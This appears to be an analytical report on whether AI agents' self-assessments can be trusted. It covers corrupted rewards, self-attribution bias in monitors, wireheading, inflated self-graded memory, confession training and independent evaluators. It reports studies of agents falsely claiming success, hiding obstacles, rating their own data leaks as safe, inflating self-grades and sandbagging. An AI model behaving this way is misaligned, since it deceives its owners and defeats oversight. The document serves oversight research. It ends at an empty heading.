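Suppose a monitor flags a compromised agent's payment, and the agent replies that the payment was correct, so the monitor must be wrong. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle that rules out this reply. Under this principle, people should set aside the reasoning that led to their own view when they decide how seriously to take someone who disagrees with them. *From Independence to Conciliationism* criticizes the principle but agrees that its purpose is to stop people from dismissing disagreement simply because they are sure they are right.

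Christensen's principle, called Independence, addresses a source that uses its own conclusions to discredit its critics, whereas Alston and Vogel were concerned with a source that vouches for itself. An agent that discredited its critics this way could explain away any number of warnings.

The exact wording is contested. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's version and to a broader one, then endorses a third. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) reports that the related view that people should become much less confident when others disagree has also had a largely negative reception. But a weak version is enough for the monitor and the payment. The agent may be right about the payment, but the owner needs some reason to believe this that doesn't rely on the agent's own view of it.

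### The robot in the shower

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put a version of the problem into mathematics. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward is a number that reflects how well it is doing. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the *true reward*, which captures what the designers want, from the *observed reward*, which is the number that reaches the agent. A *corruption function* turns one into the other:

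$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

Here *s* is the agent's state, Ṙ is the true reward, R̂ is the observed reward, and C is the corruption function. The true reward corresponds to how good an outcome really was, and the observed reward to the verdict on it.

In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, the corruption function turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it may change nothing. This is worse than random noise, which tends to average out, because the error in the shower is the same every time.

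Their No Free Lunch theorem concerns *regret*, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best strategy for its world. If any pattern of true rewards and any corruption function are possible, then every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward is reversed, so 1 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 0.2. The corruption function also changes to cancel the reversal, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. Because it can't tell the worlds apart, it behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other.

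For example, suppose a task has 10 steps, and the best strategy earns a true reward of 10 while the worst earns 0. An agent that earns 8 in this world earns 2 in the mirror world, where the best strategy also earns 10. Its regret is 2 in the first world and 8 in the second. Its safest option is to earn 5 in both, for a regret of 5, half the maximum.

The robot faces this choice when it decides whether to stay in the shower or go and bake cakes. Either the shower reward or the cake reward may be the corrupt one, and nothing the robot observes favors one possibility over the other.

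The theorem depends entirely on the assumption that any corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, because under that assumption observed rewards have effectively no connection to true ones. Real evaluators are rarely that bad. The theorem also applies equally to a human supervisor whose errors could take any form, so it isn't specific to self-grading.

So an outside evaluator helps only if there is some limit on how it can go wrong, such as the 95% and 70% in the table. Everitt and colleagues' positive results assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt. They may also assume that the designers have kept certain states free of corruption, such as those in which the agent is back in a carefully controlled lab. They show that even under these assumptions, agents that reason about possible corruption and try to correct for it can still do almost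 as badly as possible. One of their remedies is to give the agent richer feedback, which comes up again in the section on outside evaluators.

### What an admission of error is worth

Self-grades can still be useful, because an agent's admission of error can be informative even when its praise isn't. Suppose half of an agent's actions are good, and the agent approves 98% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. When it calls an action good, the chance that the action is good rises only from 50% to 52%. It rarely calls an action bad, but when it does, the chance that the action is bad rises from 50% to 83%.

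When an agent admits a mistake, the admission is better evidence that the action was bad than that the agent is sound. In the 99% row of the table, one bad self-grade lowers the chance of compromise from 10% to 2.2%, because compromised agents in that row almost never admit a mistake. But an attacker could easily fool an owner who relied on this by having the agent confess to enough harmless errors that it criticized itself as often as a sound agent does.

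Self-checks can also expose random faults. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion that if vision went wrong at random, people would notice because what they saw would keep contradicting itself. Similarly, an agent that grades the same action good in the morning and bad in the afternoon has revealed a problem without outside help. A planted rule is harder to catch this way because it can lead the agent to the same wrong answer every time.

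### When self-criticism is wrong

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an agent need not always drop a conclusion that its own self-assessment rejects, even if admissions are informative. *Epistemic akrasia* means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it.

In his main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes that one of its functions has a security hole. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but it identifies no specific error, and this time it is wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning with good reason, but the agent keeps its conclusion anyway.

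The best argument for making the agent back down is that it can't tell good warnings from bad ones, and most warnings are good. Agolli replies that the process for deciding whether to keep a conclusion may use information unavailable to the self-assessment. In his example, 1,000 conclusions have all drawn a warning, and the reasoning was defective in 900 and sound in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping a defective one loses a point, and dropping either earns nothing.

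Dropping every conclusion scores 0, and keeping every conclusion scores −800. Suppose the agent has an internal signal present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. The self-assessment has no access to this signal and instead approves a conclusion when a different cue is favorable, such as a fallible check of the disputed step.

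| Signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (agent keeps) | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present (agent keeps) | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent (agent drops) | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent (agent drops) | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

Letting the self-assessment veto the agent's conclusions would lower the score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. Most of its correct assessments are of the 836 defective conclusions that the agent would have dropped anyway.

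The self-assessment's criticism is still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. Agolli therefore recommends checking rejected conclusions before reporting them, but not withdrawing them automatically.

Agolli argues that this is possible but doesn't claim that any current system works this way. As some evidence, he cites an experiment in which a classifier that read a model's internal states separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.85, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But that experiment measured whether answers were correct. Agolli's argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and he says that no study has measured one.

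### Training an agent to agree with itself

A developer might try to remove such conflicts by rewarding the agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that the agent can reach agreement by making either one worse. It can give up sound conclusions that its self-assessment wrongly rejects, or learn to approve whatever it concludes.

He contrasts the security case with one in which an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly identifies the conclusion as unsupported, but the agent keeps it. This agent should drop its conclusion, whereas in the security case the self-assessment needs better information. Both agents have the same conflict between conclusion and self-assessment, so a rule based only on that conflict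 can't determine which one to correct.

Agolli also illustrates this with numbers. In each of two groups of 1,000 conclusions, the agent keeps 140 and the self-assessment rejects all 1,000. In one group, 95 of the 140 are sound, and in the other only 45 are. A veto would lower the first group's score by 50 points and raise the second's by 50, but the agent and the self-assessment show the same pattern of agreement and disagreement in both.

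Philosophers disagree about which side should give way in such conflicts. Many think that a credible warning removes the justification for the belief, even if the warning is mistaken. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. On Agolli's reading, this means that when a warning is misleading, the self-criticism should be abandoned. For an agent's owner, the more useful question is which side has been right in past conflicts.

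An agent can't use its own verdicts to establish whether it is compromised. Someone has to compare the conclusions it has kept with the facts, and Agolli relies on such a comparison when he defends his proposal against the charge of bootstrapping. Without that comparison, a well-informed agent that rightly resists a bad warning looks the same from the outside as a compromised agent that refuses correction.

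An agent's judgment of itself can therefore be a reason to investigate, but it can't establish its own reliability. Agolli adds that self-criticism may deserve more influence over what an agent does than over what it believes, for example by delaying an irreversible action until someone has looked into the conflict. If the expenses agent flags one of its own payments, the owner has good reason to hold the payment and check the account, but the owner still has to check some payments when the agent flags none.

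## What happens when AI agents grade their own work?

A self-grade is less useful the more often a faulty agent approves of its own actions. The previous section used invented rates, but researchers have started to measure real ones, and models often grade themselves leniently.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. That figure is a share of the misaligned episodes, not of all sessions. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents tasks made impossible by broken tools or missing files, and found that agents would hide the obstacle and report success. Developers see the problem in recent models too. Anthropic scores its models on "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the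 misaligned behaviors in GPT-5.6's coding traffic.

The cause of the leniency is hard to identify from session records. A model may grade work leniently because the work is its own, because training rewarded it for giving high grades, or because it is relying on old grades that were already too high. Controlled experiments can separate these causes.

### Judging the same action as one's own

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models rate an action more favorably when it appears to be their own. A chat model sees a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model itself. The researchers kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared:

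- *New conversation.* The action appears in the user's message, and the model rates it.
- *Earlier turn.* The action appears in the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- *Same turn.* The model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

The study used ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, none of which is still at the frontier. In the main experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The official tests for each bug then showed which patches worked.

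Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the model's ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. These scores correspond to about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100 rated in the wrong order. Most of the change came from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

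These scores are for only one of the ten monitors (models that check actions). A score of 0.99 is very high for judging code without running it, so the broken patches in this set were probably easy to spot. The drop might be larger or smaller when faults are subtle.

In another test, closer to the problem of the compromised agent, the researchers added code comments that seemed to come from the maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared to be its own work.

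To see what a fivefold rise can do, suppose that one patch in ten is unsafe and that a monitor approves 95% of the safe ones. If it approves 10% of the unsafe ones, an approved patch has about a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. If it approves 50% of them, the chance is about 5.5%. (Only the factor of five comes from the experiment.)

Individual ratings sometimes moved from one end of the scale to the other. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 could forward confidential documents to outsiders. It sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in which a model rated its own action as riskier also occurred, but they were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

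### Authorship, style and position

Telling the model that it wrote the patch did little to bias its ratings. When the patch was in a new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Ratings shifted much more when the patch was in the model's own turn, with no statement about who wrote it.

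Even then, the bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself. When the monitor rated another model's patches placed in its own turns, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognize their own answers, but they did not identify the mechanism.

This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. In the coding experiment, a monitor that scores 0.89 or 0.92 on its own work would have scored 0.99 on such a test.

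Self-attribution bias differs from *self-preference*, a model's tendency to choose its own text over someone else's. Earlier research links self-preference to familiarity, since a model's own writing is the most predictable text to it. Self-preference can also be harmless when a strong model prefers its own answers because they are better. Neither familiarity nor quality can explain self-attribution bias when the text is identical in both conditions and only its position changes.

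The obvious remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the system has to process the material again, but it seems worthwhile for any decision that matters. It won't remove the effect of a planted rule, though, if the new session loads the same memory file.

The study has other limits. Its tasks were short, so the size of the effect in long sessions is unknown. It included few examples of models doing something seriously harmful without prompting, and it excluded cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the action. The bias was also weaker and less consistent in the simpler question-answering tests, where the models mostly rated material they hadn't written.

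### When the grade is also the reward

The models in those tests gained nothing from a good grade. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) examines what happens when models do gain from one. *Wireheading* means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task, much as the robot in the previous section could stay in the shower. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves and ignored food.

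Africa and Ting first show why self-grading creates this incentive. Suppose an agent gives itself a grade between 0 and 1 in every round, and that grade is its reward. Rewards one round later count for a fraction γ of what they count for now. An agent that always awards itself 1 collects

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

If honest work earns at most *r* per round on average, with *r* below 1, then one honest round followed by the best possible future is worth at most

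$$r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The difference is at least 1 − *r* for any γ. An agent whose honest work would earn 0.2 therefore gives up at least 0.8 every time it grades itself accurately. The incentive is smaller for tasks the agent does well, and it disappears if honest work always earns full marks.

For the experiment, they trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds over 100 examples. There were three versions of the reward:

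- *Outside grade.* The model only does the task, and the correct answer determines its reward.
- *Ignored self-grade.* The model also grades itself, but the correct answer still determines its reward.
- *Self-grade as reward.* The model receives whatever grade it gives itself.

When Llama's self-grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grades, reward and accuracy were both around 0.20. So the model got almost full marks when it graded itself, but its summaries were worse than with outside grades.

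The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks make manipulation more attractive early in training. The 1 − *r* incentive is consistent with this, because honest summaries earned little in this setup.

Ignoring the self-grades removed much of the problem but left a gap of about 0.55 on summaries. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was near zero or negative. Africa and Ting interpret the remaining gap as overconfidence, but some of it may come from how they measured accuracy. They used ROUGE, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches that of a reference summary, so a good summary with different wording can score well below 1. A model that grades such a summary 0.75 may be using a different scale from ROUGE.

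The comparison between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence because the prompts and the grading step were the same in both conditions and only the source of the reward changed. It shows that the reward caused a good part of the inflation.

Grade inflation didn't always replace learning, since Mistral still reached 75% accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting point out that large models might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly, and results from two models of this size can't show which. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, if it understands that people use them to decide what it is allowed to do.

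Developers could unintentionally recreate the incentive by training an agent's next version on the runs it marks as successful. This training favors whatever earns a good self-grade, including generous grading.

### When the grade goes into memory

A self-grade can also cause lasting harm without training, if the agent stores it and relies on it later. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save each task with their answer and a score. The agents have no answer key when they write the score, so they grade themselves.

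In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers to factual questions as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The method for establishing the right answers was not the same for all models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

When an agent grades its own work, it can score wrong memories too highly, and the most overrated ones also have the most influence on its later decisions. Asadolahi and colleagues call this the *Echo Gap*.

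One way this happens is through retrieval by score, in which the agent is more likely to look up memories with high scores. In their model, the chance of retrieving a memory with score *Q* is proportional to

$$e^{Q/T}$$

The temperature *T* controls how strongly the agent favors high scores, and a lower temperature favors them more. Suppose the memory holds *R* right answers, which all score 1, and *W* wrong answers, which should all score 0 but instead score *b*. The inflation then multiplies the wrong memories' share of retrievals by

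$$A = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W\,e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}}$$

For example, take 20 wrong and 80 right memories, an inflation of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5:

| Scores | Weight of each wrong memory | Weight of each right memory | Wrong memories' share of retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 7.39 | 3.3% |
| Inflated | 4.95 | 7.39 | 14.4% |
| Ignored | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The inflation makes the agent about 4.4 times as likely to retrieve a wrong memory, but the last row shows that even inflated scores do better here than no scores. If wrong memories scored 1, their share would reach 20%, the same as if the agent ignored the scores. Inflation can't make the scores worse than no scores in this model, because right memories always have the top score.

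Real self-grades can be worse than chance. In a set of 50 factual memories, a randomly chosen right memory had only a 41% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen wrong one. This is weak evidence, because very few of the 50 memories were right.

The multiplication factor can also make the result sound worse than it is. At a temperature of 0.25, the inflation multiplies the wrong memories' share by about 22, but only because accurate scores would have kept it below 0.5%. With inflation, the share is about 10%, lower than at the higher temperature.

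Rescaling the scores can't solve the problem. If a right memory and a wrong one both score 0.8, any rule that uses only the score will treat them the same. Telling them apart requires new evidence about the individual memories.

### Errors that follow the agent's own

A second model, the corrector, can grade the memories again. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that this works only if the corrector's errors have little correlation with the agent's, a condition they call the *error-independence assumption*. The corrector's scores must also agree well with the truth.

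They derive this from a simple model of correction. Let *b* be the error in the agent's grade of a memory, and suppose the corrector's error is

$$\beta b + \eta$$

Here β measures how strongly the corrector repeats the agent's error, and η is the rest of its own error, which is unrelated to the agent's. The system moves each stored score some fraction of the way towards the corrector's score. What matters is how much the errors vary between memories, since that variation distorts their ranking. With the best choice of fraction, the correction reduces the variance of the errors by

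$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

Suppose the agent's errors have a variance of 1 and the corrector's unrelated errors have a variance of 0.25. A corrector that repeats none of the agent's errors (β = 0) can remove 80% of the variance. One that repeats half of each error can remove 50%, and one that repeats nine-tenths can remove only about 4%. At β = 1, the corrector can't remove any of the variance, and any correction makes the scores worse.

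The formula supports the claim that a corrector can share half of the agent's error and still be useful, as long as it doesn't repeat the error in full. This is weaker than the conclusion Asadolahi and colleagues draw, which is that the formula proves error independence is necessary.

They tested several correctors on 300 of Haiku's memories. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

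| Corrector | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Stored scores' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

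Only the checker with outside evidence helped much. Averaging three models was no better than using the best of them, because the two strongest tended to make the same mistakes.

The results in the table clearly favor checking against evidence over asking another model for its opinion, but they don't fully isolate how much of the gain comes from independence. The successful checker was also by far the most accurate, and none of the correctors was both accurate and strongly correlated with Haiku. Some correlation is also automatic, because a corrector's error and Haiku's error are both measured from the same true value.

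### A database agent that trusts its own grades

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a complete agent on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent looks up the four most similar past tasks and sees the grade it gave itself on each. It ignores the grades when choosing these tasks, so the retrieval formula doesn't apply. But the grades can still lead the agent to trust a wrong example once it has found it.

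The agent approved 90% of its right queries and 76% of its wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a query was right. If 54% of its queries are right, a grade of "correct" raises the chance that a particular query is right only to about 58%. As in the previous section, the agent's reports of failure are more informative than its reports of success. A grade of "wrong" raises the chance that a query is wrong from 46% to about 67%.

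The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of its four retrieved examples was a wrong answer marked as correct, and 61% wrong when all four were. The pattern also held separately for easy, medium and hard questions. But similar questions often share a source of difficulty, such as a confusing database, which could cause both the old mistake and the new one. Splitting the questions into three broad difficulty levels probably doesn't remove this effect, so the bad examples may cause only part of the increase.

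Asadolahi and colleagues also modeled how the errors compound. If the agent kept its initial error rate of 32%, about 28% of the memories it marks as correct would be wrong. But those wrong memories raise its error rate, so it stores more of them. Repeating the calculation raises that share to 39%, then 43%, and it settles near 45%, so under these conditions errors don't fill the memory completely. The actual share was 42%.

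Their correction method, LUCID, lowers a memory's grade if its query shows signs of being wrong. It checks whether the query crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice. It also checks for an empty result where the question expects an answer, and for a name in the query that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old example. None of these checks needs the correct answer or another model call.

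The checks miss many wrong queries, but about 90% of the queries they flag are wrong. That is enough to help. If downgrading a wrong memory does as much good as downgrading a right one does harm, the checks help as long as more than half of their flags are correct.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
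| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

LUCID beat self-graded memory by 1.9 points in the first run (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and by 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). Two runs on one benchmark is a small sample, but the agents differed only in their stored grades, so this is good evidence that inflated grades caused some of the errors. The agent with uncorrected self-grades still did slightly better than the one without memory.

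### When learning from self-grades works

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from self-graded memory in *ReasoningBank*. Nakayashiki used their memory system's lesson-writing instructions in his experiment on luck. After each task, the model that did the work judges whether it succeeded, without an answer key. It then writes up to three short lessons about what worked after a success or what to avoid after a failure. For each new task, the agent receives the lessons from the most similar past task.

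The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed according to official checks, not their own grades. WebArena has 684 tasks on simulated websites, and SWE-Bench-Verified has 500 software bugs.

| Test | Model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 |
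| SWE-Bench-Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 |

Memory helped in every row, and the agents also needed fewer steps on average. Part of the gain came from learning from failures. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

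The agent did worse on shopping tasks when it looked up lessons from more past tasks. Its success rate was 49.7% with one past task, 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons may conflict with each other or add noise.

The self-grades behind these gains were right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To find out how much the grading errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the grades with simulated ones of varying accuracy. The agent did about equally well when the grades were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and best when they were always right.

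ReasoningBank concludes that its method tolerates errors in its grades. But the paper simulated those errors by flipping correct grades at random, so they fell on all kinds of tasks and in both directions. The simulation doesn't test for the errors that Asadolahi and colleagues worry about, which fall where the agent itself tends to go wrong and usually turn failures into successes.

The main results are stronger evidence on this point because they used the model's real grades, including any errors the grader shared with the agent. Memory still helped, so some overlap between the agent's mistakes and its grader's is tolerable, but how much is still unknown.

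Asadolahi and colleagues don't think their results contradict ReasoningBank's. In their view, self-graded memory can help when work that looks right usually is, and becomes risky when it often isn't. The accuracy of the grades fits this explanation. The database agent's approval rates imply that its grades were right about 60% of the time, hardly better than the 54% it would get by calling every query correct. ReasoningBank's grader was considerably more accurate.

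Another likely reason is that ReasoningBank's grader receives the task, the agent's actions and the final state of the web page, which often shows whether an order went through or a setting changed. This information comes in a separate prompt, which resembles the new conversation in which Khullar and colleagues found the least bias. A self-grade is probably most useful when the result is visible, the grader checks it in a fresh context, and a wrong grade does little harm.

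These results cover only ordinary mistakes. Neither ReasoningBank's main experiments nor the database tests involved an agent that someone had deliberately misled. A grader with 72.7% accuracy may be much less accurate on the cases an attacker picks.

### Training models to confess

Developers can try to train models to give honest self-reports instead of working around inaccurate ones. Without such training, honesty varies widely between models. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule during realistic office work. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in 10 cases. The six models that broke the most rules each disclosed the violation in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 cases, while the other six each disclosed it in most of theirs.

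The models with the most to report were the least likely to report it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on self-reports. Asking models in advance how honest they are doesn't help much either. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about their typical behavior. In 96.4% of their answers, they said they openly admit mistakes, but they did so in only 22.9% of the cases observed in real tasks.

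OpenAI researchers have tried rewarding a model's honesty separately from its answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model first answers a request as usual, then writes a *confession* that lists what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did each of these things, and what it was unsure about. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for cheating and can earn a second one by admitting it.

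Unlike the model in Africa and Ting's experiment, which got more reward by giving itself a higher grade, the model here gets more reward by giving an accurate account. Something other than the model decides whether the account is accurate.

The judge can make mistakes too, so the model could learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier than fooling the judge. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests for a hard programming task with a real solution and a 50% chance of passing them by cheating, so cheating earns more. A lie in the model's confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge only has to check that one claim. Honesty earns more if an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time.

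They tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text with an exact number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge got worse at noticing failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate during training and were eventually right in nearly 100% of cases. In one confession, the model wrote that its first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words despite the label.

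Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on tests that differed from the training tasks. Training changed little when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had misbehaved, it was much more likely after training to admit that this had made it fail an objective. The opposite happened on a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly, in this case because models scoring above a limit would not be deployed. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

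These results are preliminary and come from the people who developed the method. Another model sorted the confessions into honest and dishonest ones, so its mistakes may affect the comparison.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could also, in theory, make a model worse at its normal work, because it changes the same weights the model uses for that work. The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in separate weights that are switched on only for the report. The paper also describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden goals.

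A confession comes after the action, so it can't prevent or undo a harmful payment. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer their questions honestly but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They suggest also reading the model's reasoning, which can reveal what a fixed list of questions misses.

The most important limit for a compromised agent is that it can only report a problem it has detected. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. The expenses agent with a planted rule in its memory would probably report no problems.

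## What makes an outside evaluator independent?

The expenses agent can't report a planted rule that it hasn't noticed, so its owner needs a verdict from somewhere else. An *outside evaluator* is an evaluator that the agent can't alter and whose evidence doesn't come through the agent. Such an evaluator can still miss the fault if it makes the same mistakes as the agent or measures the wrong thing. Independence therefore has four requirements:

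- *Control.* The agent can't alter the evaluator, its instructions or its verdicts.
- *Evidence.* The evaluator learns about the outcome by a route that doesn't pass through the agent.
- *Errors.* The evaluator and the agent don't tend to go wrong on the same cases.
- *Measure.* The evaluator measures what the owner cares about.

In the table, the expenses agent has paid the wrong company and reported that every claim is settled. The owner could use any of four evaluators, and each column shows whether the evaluator meets the requirement.

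| Evaluator | Control | Evidence | Errors | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second session of the same model, which checks that the agent's report is complete | Yes | No | No | No |
| A stronger model with the same job | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| A script that counts payments on the bank statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A script that compares payees on the bank statement with a list the agent can't edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

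Only the last script would catch the payment, although it is far less capable than either model. The stronger model may reason better than the agent, but the report doesn't show who should have received the money. Even the script depends on someone keeping the list of payees correct.

### One agent, three evaluators

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much the evidence matters. The study is a pilot with a small sample by two independent researchers.

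An agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle it proposed one change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the system undid the rejected ones. The visitors were simulated, and a program calculated signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear signup button, the page size, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text. Each run used the same simulated visitors throughout, so chance couldn't make a good change look bad.

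To meet the control requirement, Park and Choi put the agent and the simulator on separate networks and placed a secret string on the simulator's side. A run could start only if the researchers' machine could fetch the string and the agent could not. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every cycle and never found it.

They compared three evaluators:

- *The agent itself.* The system accepted a change if the agent made one and gave a reason for it.
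- *A judge.* A stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions can make a page larger and reduce signups. It had no access to the signup numbers.
- *The simulator.* The system accepted a change only if signups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The site started with about 33 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them. The table lists these changes as bad and the others as good.

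| Evaluator | Bad changes accepted | Good changes rejected | Share of accepted changes that were bad | Signups at the peak | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 0% | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The judge | 40% | 37.5% | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge's percentages are based on only 18 changes. It accepted 4 of the 10 bad changes and 5 of the 8 good ones, so the 44% means that 4 of the 9 accepted changes were bad. On these numbers, the judge's approval raised the chance that a change was good only from 44% (8 of 18) to 56% (5 of 9).

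In one run, the agent recorded six improvements in a row, but the last three changes each lowered signups. The first three removed unnecessary steps and added a clear headline and button, which took signups from 33 to 104. The next three added a claim about the site's popularity, an email field and a customer testimonial. All three are common advice for such pages, but signups fell to 91.

The judge read accurate files and could work out the page's size and the text's length, but it didn't know how strongly either one affected signups. For example, it approved a styled banner with a list of benefits, and signups fell by 23. An evaluator can therefore fail the evidence requirement even if the agent hides nothing, because the work may not contain evidence of its own effects.

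Most of the simulator's benefit seems to come from accepting the right changes. The simulator also gave the agent the signup numbers, which could have helped the agent choose its next change, so Park and Choi tested giving it only the verdicts. Those runs ended with 110 signups on average, compared with 113 when the agent also got the numbers.

### When the work contains the answer

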